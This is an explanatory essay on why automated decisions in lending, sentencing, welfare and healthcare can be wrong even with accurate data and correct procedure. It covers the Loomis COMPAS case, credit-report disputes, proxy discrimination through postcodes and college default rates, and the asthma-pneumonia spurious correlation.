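# When automated decisions go wrong although the data are right and the rules were followed

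## What can a person check in an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that an official makes using a computer's score. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to set benefits, employers to sift job applications, and courts to judge who is likely to reoffend. Someone who objects to a decision can usually ask for a check of the data about them, the legal authority for the decision, and the steps that led to it. Some decisions pass all of these checks, because the data are right and everyone followed the rules, but still reach the wrong conclusion.

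Eric Loomis's case shows where checking tends to stop. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged him with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's results from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and violence. The judge cited this, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

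Loomis argued on appeal that he could not tell whether his COMPAS score was accurate, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence. It pointed to 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, including twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could have disputed any of those answers. He could not see how the program weighed them, and the court held that due process did not require it, provided that judges observe certain limits. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The ruling is therefore very clear about what Loomis was entitled to check. It is poor evidence that the score harmed him, because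 the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

### From records to a refusal

In an invented example, Nora, a delivery driver, asks her bank for $18,000 to replace her van. The bank puts her application through a *model*, a formula that uses facts about a person to estimate something nobody knows yet, in this case whether she will repay. A computer fitted the formula to *training data*, the records of many thousands of earlier borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The model's *prediction* is a 23% chance that Nora will default. This number is a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a person is to have some property or outcome. The bank turns the score into a decision by applying a *threshold*, or cut-off. It refuses everyone whose risk is 20% or more, so it refuses Nora.

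If Nora would have repaid, she is a *false positive*, a person flagged for an outcome that would not have happened. False positives can occur even when the system works as intended. If a 23% default risk is exactly right for applicants like her, 77 out of every 100 would have repaid, and the bank turns away all 100. It may have sound commercial reasons, since one default can cost more than several repaid loans earn. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one because the bank has to decide how many false positives it will accept, and it cannot work that out from data alone, however much it has.

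### Facts, authority, procedure, inference

The bank's decision to refuse Nora can go wrong in its facts, in the bank's authority and the rule it applied, in its procedure, or in the inference from the facts to the conclusion. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of problems, which includes false or incomplete data about the individual, software that misstates the governing law, and officials who misread the system's recommendations. It also includes probabilistic tools, which produce some errors "even when everything is done perfectly."

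Facts are the easiest thing to check. Suppose the bank's file still shows a car loan that Nora paid off in March, so her debts look larger than they are. She sends in the closing statement, and the bank corrects the file and runs the model again. This is an *input check*, a check that the facts a system used about a person are true, complete and current. Such challenges can also succeed in court. In *Contestability*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), which Walter Barry and others won after Michigan refused them welfare assistance because a database wrongly listed outstanding felony warrants against them.

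The bank may instead have the facts right but misapply its own policy. The policy might set a 25% threshold for existing customers such as Nora, and a clerk might have used the figure for new applicants. Or the bank may have missed a step. US law requires a lender that refuses credit because of a credit report to notify the applicant, and this bank might have sent nothing. A *procedural check* covers both kinds of fault by testing whether the decision-maker had authority, applied the stated rule and followed the required steps. Bellovin also cites a 2017 ruling in which the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the state's human services department had introduced a new method for allocating home care without giving proper notice. A successful procedural challenge doesn't always change the outcome, and Nora might get her notice and a fresh review but be refused again. Kaminski and Urban (2021),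 in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort schemes for contesting decisions partly by how far they emphasise procedure or establish substantive rights.

Now suppose the file is accurate, the 20% threshold is the right one, and the bank has sent the notice, but Nora's score is still 23%. In the training data, self-employed people who had moved house three times in four years defaulted unusually often, and Nora fits that description. She moved to follow her delivery contracts, but the model has no field for that. She objects to the *inference*, the step from facts about a person to a conclusion about them, and neither kind of check covers it.

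Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision "will score medium or high" for risk of violence on COMPAS, even with no violent offence on record. Those facts could all be true and pass an input check. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) asks courts to consider the data separately from the algorithm that interprets them, and to allow challenges to both. The algorithm is much harder to challenge, and in many places the law limits challenges to inferences.

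### Why start with inputs and procedure?

These checks are useful, partly because they are easy to carry out. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. The bank could offer her a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "with a lower ratio you would have been approved". That would expose the error only if the bank happened to mention the ratio rather than some other factor. Asking her to confirm the record is easier and finds the error directly.

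Nora is also the right person to ask whether she has paid off her car, but she can't be expected to know whether a model trained on other people's loans is reliable. Huang and Grote point out that judging this takes statistical, computational and methodological expertise. They would leave the job to experts, with the public assured that somebody competent has done it.

A corrected fact can also put the bank in an awkward position. Suppose Nora proves that her debts are lower than the bank recorded, and the model approves her when it is run on the true figure. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that the bank can then resist only by doubting the model it relies on for everyone else. Nora is holding the bank to its own view of fair lending rather than asking it to adopt hers, which matters because most such disputes end in negotiation and never reach a judge. Her argument doesn't weaken as models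 improve, because even a flawless model gives an unsupported answer when the debt figure it uses is false.

Finally, the reviewer need not be a better judge of risk than the system. In the Loomis case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem"; the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They could still see that Loomis had received the 21 answers and had a chance to correct them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) builds a whole proposal on this sort of competence. Courts would look at whether an agency had followed proper procedures for auditing its AI system, something they know how to do, and would not have to become experts in machine learning. (That does assume the audits themselves are any good.)

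A person can check all this only if they can see the file. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is too short and her debts too high. She has reasons but can't verify the data behind them. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had reached a result, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access to evidence caused the wins, because the gap is almost certainly due to selection, with stronger cases more likely to reach the stage where evidence is obtained.

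### How often do such checks succeed?

Credit reports offer the best measure of what people can check, because US law has long let people dispute them. The credit bureaus that compile the reports generally have 30 days to investigate a dispute and must delete anything they find to be false or cannot verify. For its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 people review their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper. Of these, 262 found and disputed something that might affect their credit score.

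| Result | People | Share of the 262 who disputed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one change to a report | 206 | 79% |
| Every disputed item dealt with | 97 | 37% |
| A changed credit score | 129 | 49% |
| A move to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 20% |

So roughly four in five got a change, and one in five got a change likely to bring a cheaper loan. That is a strong result for a procedure that needs a letter and some paperwork. The FTC's follow-up *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) looked again at 202 of the people with changes a year later and found that a deleted item had come back for only two.

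These numbers may be too high or too low. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and those who did had a helper, which most people don't. A change also doesn't prove there was an error, because bureaus must delete what they can't verify. But some real errors surely remained. Of 121 people the FTC interviewed about unresolved disputes, 84 still believed that the bureau had something wrong, and half of those planned to give up.

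The study is old, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) still cites it as the landmark figure. The pressure on the bureaus has changed since then. ProPublica (2026) analysed complaints made through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices the bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20% of these in the consumer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025, as the Trump administration cut the agency back. Equifax, which had just signed a binding agreement to reform its dispute process, showed no similar fall. The bureaus blame a flood of illegitimate complaints from credit-repair firms, which may be part of the reason but doesn't obviously explain why the company under a federal order held up. One Colorado accountant spent most of a year trying to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her report, even though she had a letter from the loan's account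 manager confirming that she didn't owe it. An input check can be cheap, easy to use and plainly in the person's favour, and still fail because nobody makes the company carry it out.

### What makes a decision bad?

Nora might object to her refusal in three different ways. She might say that the prediction was false because she would have repaid. She might say that the evidence did not support the prediction because people with her record default less often than the model estimates. Or she might accept the estimate and still call the refusal unjust.

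Freiesleben and colleagues give the first two complaints an exact form. Let *y* be 1 if Nora would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision that matches the outcome approves her exactly when *y* = 1. The bank can't observe *y*, so it has to go by her facts, *x*. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and let *τ* be the threshold, here 0.8, because the bank accepts only risks of default below 20%. The warranted decision is then:

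approve if *p(x)* > *τ*, otherwise refuse.

The bank doesn't have *p* or, for certain, *x*. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the facts on its file, *x̃*. What it actually does is:

approve if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*, otherwise refuse.

The two lines differ in two places, and either difference can make a decision unwarranted. The file may be wrong, so that *x̃* is not *x*, or the model may be wrong, so that *p̂* is not *p*. An input check corrects errors in the file but not in the model.

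A prediction can also be false without being unwarranted, or the reverse. If Nora's true risk is 23% and she would have repaid, the refusal was warranted even though the prediction was false. If her true risk is 12%, the refusal was unwarranted, even if she would have lost her contracts the next month and defaulted. The bank will rarely learn whether someone it refused would have repaid, because that person never got the loan.

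The formulas do not cover the complaint of injustice. Freiesleben and colleagues leave it out on purpose because they want to hold decision-makers to the standards those decision-makers have set, and this complaint is about the standards themselves. Nora might argue that a 20% threshold is too harsh, or that a bank should not count house moves against people whose work forces them to move, and more accurate data would not resolve either objection.

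Loomis's appeal touched on all three. Nobody could find out whether he would have reoffended on probation, because the judge did not give him probation. On warrant, his expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California, and Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of how well the tool worked on its own population. Loomis also objected to any use of his sex in the score, arguing that a generalisation about men could be statistically accurate and still be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex, and that including it made the scores more accurate. The second reply answers a complaint about warrant, but Loomis had already allowed that the statistics might be right.

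## How can a decision discriminate without using the protected trait?

Northpointe could have answered Loomis's objection about his sex by removing that input from COMPAS. Sex is a *protected trait*, meaning that the law forbids basing certain decisions on it. A reviewer can easily confirm that a model has no field for it. Researchers call leaving out the protected trait *fairness through unawareness*. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) accepts the standard criticism of this approach, that other inputs, called *proxies*, can carry the same information. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that uses taste in music as a proxy for race, and points out that several innocent-looking inputs can jointly serve as a proxy even when none of them does so alone.

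### An example with two postcodes

Suppose Nora's bank gets 100 applications from each of two postcodes. Of people with protected trait A, 20% default, and of people without it, 10% do. People with A make up 80% of the first postcode and 20% of the second. The postcode itself makes no difference, so someone with A is equally likely to default in either place. The bank deletes the trait and fits a model to postcodes alone, which gives each postcode its average risk:

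first postcode: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

second postcode: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

Ben lives in the first postcode and doesn't have trait A. His risk is 10%, but the model scores him 18% because of who his neighbours are. If the bank's threshold is 15%, it refuses everyone in the first postcode, which means 80 of the 100 people with A and 20 of the 100 without. Ben's address is correct and the bank applied the same rule to everybody, so checking the inputs or the procedure would not help him. The scores also match the outcomes, since 18% of the people in the first postcode default.

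Economists know this effect as omitted-variable bias. Let *r* be a person's risk of default. Let *x* be 1 in the first postcode and 0 in the second, and let *t* be 1 for people with trait A and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the risk is:

*r* = *a* + *b*·*x* + *g*·*t*

Here *b* is the postcode's own effect and *g* is the trait's effect. The trait is also more common in one postcode than the other, so its average value depends on *x*:

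average *t* = *c* + *d*·*x*

The slope *d* states how much *t* rises, on average, when *x* goes up by one. A model without *t* has to make do with *x*, and putting the second line into the first gives what it will learn:

*r* = (*a* + *g*·*c*) + (*b* + *g*·*d*)·*x*

The weight on the postcode changes from *b* to *b* + *g*·*d*. In the example, *b* is 0, *g* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the weight is 0.06, which is the six-percentage-point difference between 18% and 12%. The extra weight is zero only if the trait doesn't predict default (*g* = 0) or the postcode doesn't track the trait (*d* = 0).

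Someone who inspects the finished model sees only the sum. Suppose van theft is common in the first postcode and raises everyone's risk there by four points. The weight would then be ten points, and the inspector could not tell from the model that four came from theft and six from trait A. With many inputs, each has its own *d*, and together they may predict the trait much better than a postcode does. If they predicted it perfectly, deleting the trait would not change any score.

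A model can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain that training favours whatever improves the prediction, whatever the reason. If the law bars an insurer's model from using genetic test results and family history, the model can still draw on television habits, spending and location data. Banning the obvious proxies leads the model to use less obvious ones. They call such discrimination "virtually inevitable", but only where the protected trait predicts the outcome in a way that no available neutral data captures more directly.

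That condition determines whether more data would help. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so any information about who has the gene, even indirect, will always improve a model's predictions of the disease, and more data will provide more of that information. But if a job calls for tall people and the employer has no record of height, a model might infer applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix, since men are taller on average. Giving the model their heights would make that inference unnecessary. Car insurance falls between these two cases. Sex predicts young drivers' claims partly because young women drive more carefully. Care used to be hard to measure, but devices that record sudden braking now measure some of it.

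### When does using a proxy count as discrimination?

Almost any input correlates somewhat with race or sex, so correlation alone is not enough to define proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz define it as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and whose usefulness comes at least partly from "the very fact that it produces a disparate impact." In redlining, banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black districts, and the harm was useful to them because they wanted fewer Black customers. Such harm can also be useful to a company that only wants good predictions.

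Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the definition with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership carries information about both genes and race, but they would say that the insurer is discriminating by proxy only on genes, because membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic test results, but would probably predict them as well as before if it included race. Black customers might still pay more, which may well be objectionable, but it would not be proxy discrimination on race under this definition.

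Tschantz compares this account with several rivals. On the loosest, any input correlated with the trait is a proxy for it. That would cover a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia, merely because the variant is more common in some racial groups. Datta and colleagues, by his account, require the correlation to run both ways, so that the input predicts the trait and the trait predicts the input. The model's output must also change when that input changes. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy by its causes: the trait must lie somewhere upstream of it. Discrimination then means that setting the proxy *z* to a different value would change the decisions:

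Pr(decision | *do*(*z* = 1)) ≠ Pr(decision | *do*(*z* = 0))

The *do* marks a value that an experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that she merely observes.

Two of Tschantz's examples show how these definitions differ. In the first, a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model uses members' locker numbers to predict which exit they will want. In the second, an employer wants to avoid people with high medical costs, so it prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. In this example, the trait that the employer may not use is future medical costs.

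| Definition | Locker number, to predict an exit | Willingness to gather carts, to avoid medical costs |
|---|---|---|
| Any correlation | Counts | Counts |
| Datta and colleagues | Doesn't count: sex doesn't predict the locker number | Depends on how well each predicts the other |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Counts: sex determines the locker room | Doesn't count: good health causes both |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Doesn't count: the locker's position does the predicting | Counts: the link with medical costs is the whole point |

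The causal definition and Prince and Schwarcz's give opposite answers in both cases. Prince and Schwarcz's answers seem better, because nobody at the gym has much to complain about, while the applicants with poor health plainly do. Tschantz leaves the choice between definitions open and concludes that the term covers a cluster of concerns and fits better as more of the relationships hold. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) works with two elements from his list, whether an input could reveal the trait and whether the model uses it.

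Prince and Schwarcz's definition also suggests testing for a proxy by putting the trait back in, refitting the model and checking whether the weight on the suspect input falls. In Ben's case the postcode's weight would fall from six points to zero. But Tschantz describes a case where such a test misleads, in which two inputs predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives each input a weight of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when both are used. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever input they started with is a proxy for the other, and can't tell whether that is right without knowledge of the subject.

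Asking whether a model "uses" the protected trait can be just as misleading. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, work with a set of German credit records in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. One model might approve single men who want a car, and another might approve single people who want a car. Only the first uses gender, yet both make the same decision about every real applicant in the records. They prove that such a pair of models can exist whenever real people's characteristics make one input a proxy for the protected trait. They call an explanation a factor in proxy discrimination if it leaves out the trait but the real people it fits all share the same value of that trait. In their example, an applicant named Yahya gets a good credit rating, and the facts that suffice for it include being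 single and wanting a car. His gender isn't among them, but no woman in the records could have been rated well on those grounds.

### Earnest and the colleges' default rates

On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student lender. Since 2015 Earnest had refinanced student loans using a scorecard, a model with inputs and weights that its staff expected to predict default and chose for that reason. One input was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with each college. Earnest converted this rate into a subscore that counted toward the applicant's total, and a higher total brought a better interest rate. Two people with the same income and debts could get different offers because earlier borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates.

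The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest used it until 13 September 2017. According to the Office, the company never tested its models for unequal effects. Its own policy required written certification that each new criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but its compliance officer never received one. Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions, so the alleged disparity could have carried over.

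Applicants would have had trouble finding this out. Staff who turned down a loan chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu lacked some of the educational inputs. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. An applicant denied a loan because of her college's default rate might have received a letter giving the wrong reason, and could have spent weeks disputing it.

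The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any model, and requires it to test its models for fair lending every year. It also ends a rule, in use until June 2023, that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The law firm Frost Brown Todd places the case among the state actions that followed a cutback in federal enforcement, in *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*.

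Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement does not state how large the disparity was, or whether the default rate stood in for race as the postcode does in Ben's case. Colleges differ in what their graduates earn, so the rate might predict default just as well among applicants of a single race. Testing this would require refitting the model with race included. The Office could proceed without that test because it relied on disparate impact, a US legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects alone. Because people chose this input, the case is not evidence that a learning system reconstructed race by itself.

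### Dropping inputs, or correcting for the trait

Massachusetts's remedy was to ban the input. That works if no other input carries the same information, which is doubtful when a lender also knows applicants' degrees, jobs and addresses. The *g*·*d* part of the weight can move to another input that correlates with the trait. The lender also loses *b*, whatever legitimate information the banned input provided about risk.

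A stricter version lists the only inputs a company may use. Under the Affordable Care Act, US health insurers can vary premiums by just four things: whether the plan covers a family, where its members live, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz rate this among the most effective strategies, but perhaps the least workable. It makes sophisticated modelling almost pointless, and companies can respond by selecting customers in other ways, as one insurer did when it used a square-dancing event to attract healthy older people. Prince and Schwarcz also doubt that such limits would suit loans, which society doesn't guarantee to everyone.

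The opposite approach is to use the trait to remove its influence. Prince and Schwarcz take the method from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The bank first fits the model with the trait included, so that the postcode gets only its own weight, *b*. It then scores all applicants as if they had the population's average value of the trait, 0.5 in the example.

| Model | With A, first postcode | Without A, first postcode (Ben) | With A, second postcode | Without A, second postcode | Gap between the groups' average scores |
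|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and postcode | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Postcode only | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 3.6 points |
| Trait included, then averaged | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 points |

The correction closes the gap. If van theft did add four points in the first postcode, the correction would keep those four and remove only the six that came from trait A. But in the simple example, the bank can no longer distinguish between applicants. Ben gains three points, while the 80 people without A in the second postcode lose three.

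The method also requires the bank to collect data on a trait that it may not use in its decisions, and the bank then learns how well that trait predicts default. Prince and Schwarcz worry that this knowledge could tempt some companies to discriminate deliberately. They also expect legal challenges, because the method takes people's trait into account when fitting the model, and they doubt that regulators have the expertise to check that companies apply it properly.

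### Looking for a model that is fairer and as accurate

All of this assumes that there is one best model for the data and that any departure from it reduces accuracy. But often many models do about equally well and still give the same person different decisions, which is known as *predictive multiplicity*. In a small example from Höltgen and Oliver, four equally common kinds of applicant have true chances of success of 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%, and anyone whose score is at least 50% is approved. They construct three models that all pass a standard check, which is that among people given the same score, the share who succeed matches that score. One model approves a single kind of applicant, another approves two and the third approves all four.

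Those three models can differ only slightly in accuracy. The best possible rule approves the last two kinds of applicant and is right 61% of the time. The model that approves only the last kind is right 59% of the time, even though it rejects a further quarter of all applicants. The outcome for people with a 55% chance is close to a coin toss, so rejecting them loses little accuracy. If many members of one group are near the line, a choice of model that hardly affects accuracy can greatly change how many of them are approved.

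This is why Höltgen and Oliver think that researchers have dismissed unawareness too quickly. At Ben's bank, the two groups' *base rates*, the share of each group that defaults, differ by only 10 points. But with the trait in the model and a threshold of 15%, the bank refuses everyone with A and nobody without it, a gap of 100 points. Deleting the trait cuts the gap to 60 points, since the bank now refuses 80% of the people with A and 20% of the others. It makes 100 loans either way, but the expected defaults among them rise from 10 to 12. Whether two more defaults matter much to the bank depends on its margins. Ben is also worse off, because the first model would have approved him.

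Höltgen and Oliver show that including the protected trait is especially risky in logistic regression, a widely used method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Including the trait shifts the total for everyone in a group by the same amount, so many people near the threshold can cross it at once. Across several datasets, they find that models without the trait can be almost as accurate and considerably more equal. They also re-examine an Austrian system that used gender to help decide which unemployed people got job training. Officials had defended the system by saying its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver find that a model without gender would have performed equally well and been fairer.

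Höltgen and Oliver's result is compatible with Prince and Schwarcz's warning, because it depends on how much the other inputs reveal about the protected trait. If they reveal it completely, deleting the trait has no effect. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) also reports that leaving the trait out beat explicit fairness corrections, but it used synthetic loan data and cautions that real records may contain stronger proxies. Höltgen and Oliver claim only that leaving out a protected trait is worth considering and that anyone who includes one, such as gender, should have to justify it.

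A lender can also search directly for a fairer model among those that are almost equally accurate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to sample from these models and pick the fairest. Globus-Harris and Garg, in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, note that the search takes a lot of computing and that it is hard to guarantee the chosen model will do as well on new applicants. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the promised gains in fairness may not materialise.

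In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) imagines a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both are proxies for divorce, and both lose all their predictive power once marital status enters the model. He argues that a lender should drop proxies whenever it can do so without losing accuracy, for instance by using military service instead if it predicted default equally well and had no connection with marital status. He admits that such a substitute is unlikely, because anything that predicts default so well is probably correlated with divorce too. Where a fairer model would be slightly less accurate, he suggests a legal cap on how much proxies may contribute.

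The bank has the model and the data needed for the search, but Fagan doubts that anyone could give it a reason to conduct a costly search or trust it to do so honestly. He would leave the search to the people who sue, provided they can get data to test. Ben's own file would not help, because everything in it is correct. Ben would need the records of applicants from both postcodes, including which of them have trait A.

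## How does a system draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data?

Ben's bank misjudged him because its model had no field for the trait that predicted default. Systems can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate records because their builders made a false assumption about those records. A hospital may rely on a pattern in its past cases that no longer holds once doctors act on it. An insurer may predict a quantity that is easy to measure instead of the one it cares about. A welfare agency may treat a yearly income as if it had arrived in equal instalments.

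### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. One method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

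A system learned from accurate hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than other people's. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would therefore have denied these patients the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The rule relied on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that is real in the training data but fails when conditions change or when someone acts on the prediction.

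Developers normally test a model on *held-out data*, records they set aside before fitting it. That would not have helped here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, sent all of them to intensive care and lost 5%. If it had sent them home, 25% would have died. A developer fits a model to 700 of these records, picked at random, and keeps 300 for the test. The model gives patients with asthma a 5% risk of death. About 15 of the 300 test patients died, which matches the prediction, so the model looks accurate. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. It can now expect 25 deaths among its next 100 patients with asthma, up from five.

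The test gives no warning because the 300 patients got the same treatment as the 700. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would only confirm the 5% more precisely. The model estimates

Pr(death | asthma) = 5%

but the hospital needs to know

Pr(death | asthma, *do*(send home)) = 25%

As before, *do* marks something that a person imposes rather than observes. The hospital has never sent such a patient home, so its records can't supply the second number. If a doctor corrected the model by raising its predicted death rate for asthma patients to 25%, the model would even score worse on the test, because it would predict 75 deaths among the 300 test patients, five times as many as occurred.

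Caruana and colleagues' results show that a model can score well on held-out data even though it has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. They went back to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, and used 9,847 patients for fitting and 4,352 for testing. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Their preferred model, which had learned the asthma pattern, scored 0.857, the best of the five methods compared.

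### Reading the model

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment for pneumonia, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could find the weight on asthma and change it. The case is therefore a near miss, and nobody has shown that the pattern caused a death.

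The newer model of Caruana and colleagues is almost as easy to read. It adds up a separate term for each input:

total = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

This model works like logistic regression, except that each term can be any curve instead of only a straight line, and a few terms depend on two inputs at once. A doctor can look at each term as a graph and redraw it or set it to zero. If the developers removed asthma from the inputs before fitting the model, its weight could move to a related input such as wheezing, as the trait's weight moved to Ben's postcode.

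In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, two odd patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. They can't confirm this from the data, because none of the 46 inputs records how the hospital treated anyone. Risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. Retirement might explain the first jump. The second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but it could also be an accident of the fitting. In his slides for the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that jumps at round numbers almost always reflect social or policy effects.

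Reading a model exposes false patterns only if the reader knows enough medicine to recognize them and has time to look at everything. The asthma rule was easy to catch because any doctor would find it absurd, but a false pattern that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. The method is also harder to use on large models. When Caruana and colleagues built a similar model of hospital readmissions with nearly 4,000 inputs, they discussed its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

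### Shortcuts

One blood test in the pneumonia data gave the model information that nobody had meant to provide. The test measures blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing. Most patients' files had a zero for this test, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model lowered its risk estimate for these patients. Doctors apparently didn't order the test for people who looked healthy, so a missing result reflected a doctor's impression of the patient.

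Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* when a model predicts from something that happens to accompany a condition rather than from signs of the condition itself. For example, a model may rate patients as safer if their files show no blood tests. This works only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If a hospital cut back on blood tests to save money, very sick patients would also have none on file, and the model would underestimate their risk.

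Images and text offer many more shortcuts of this kind. A model that reads chest X-rays might learn to recognise the portable machine that staff wheel to patients too ill to move. A language model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other might rely on the word "not". Developers can look for such shortcuts by testing on data from somewhere else. Testing at a hospital that used portable machines for all its patients would quickly reveal the X-ray model's shortcut. But testing at a second hospital would probably not reveal the asthma pattern, since other hospitals also rush patients with asthma and pneumonia into intensive care. The shortcut has to fail in the test data, and developers can't arrange that unless they already suspect what it is. For the asthma pattern, they would need data on patients with asthma who had been sent home at random, and Caruana and colleagues note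 that such experiments are usually unethical.

Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how people use it. Caruana's slides describe the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die given the care they normally get, and the model predicts that correctly.

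### Predicting cost in place of illness

The pneumonia models at least predicted the outcome that doctors cared about. Often that outcome is hard to measure, so developers have the model predict a measurable quantity instead, called a *stand-in target*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case in which medical cost was the stand-in for illness.

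Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm in the study used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's costs for the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

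Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. Sicker people need more care, insurers record costs precisely, and the program was partly meant to save money.

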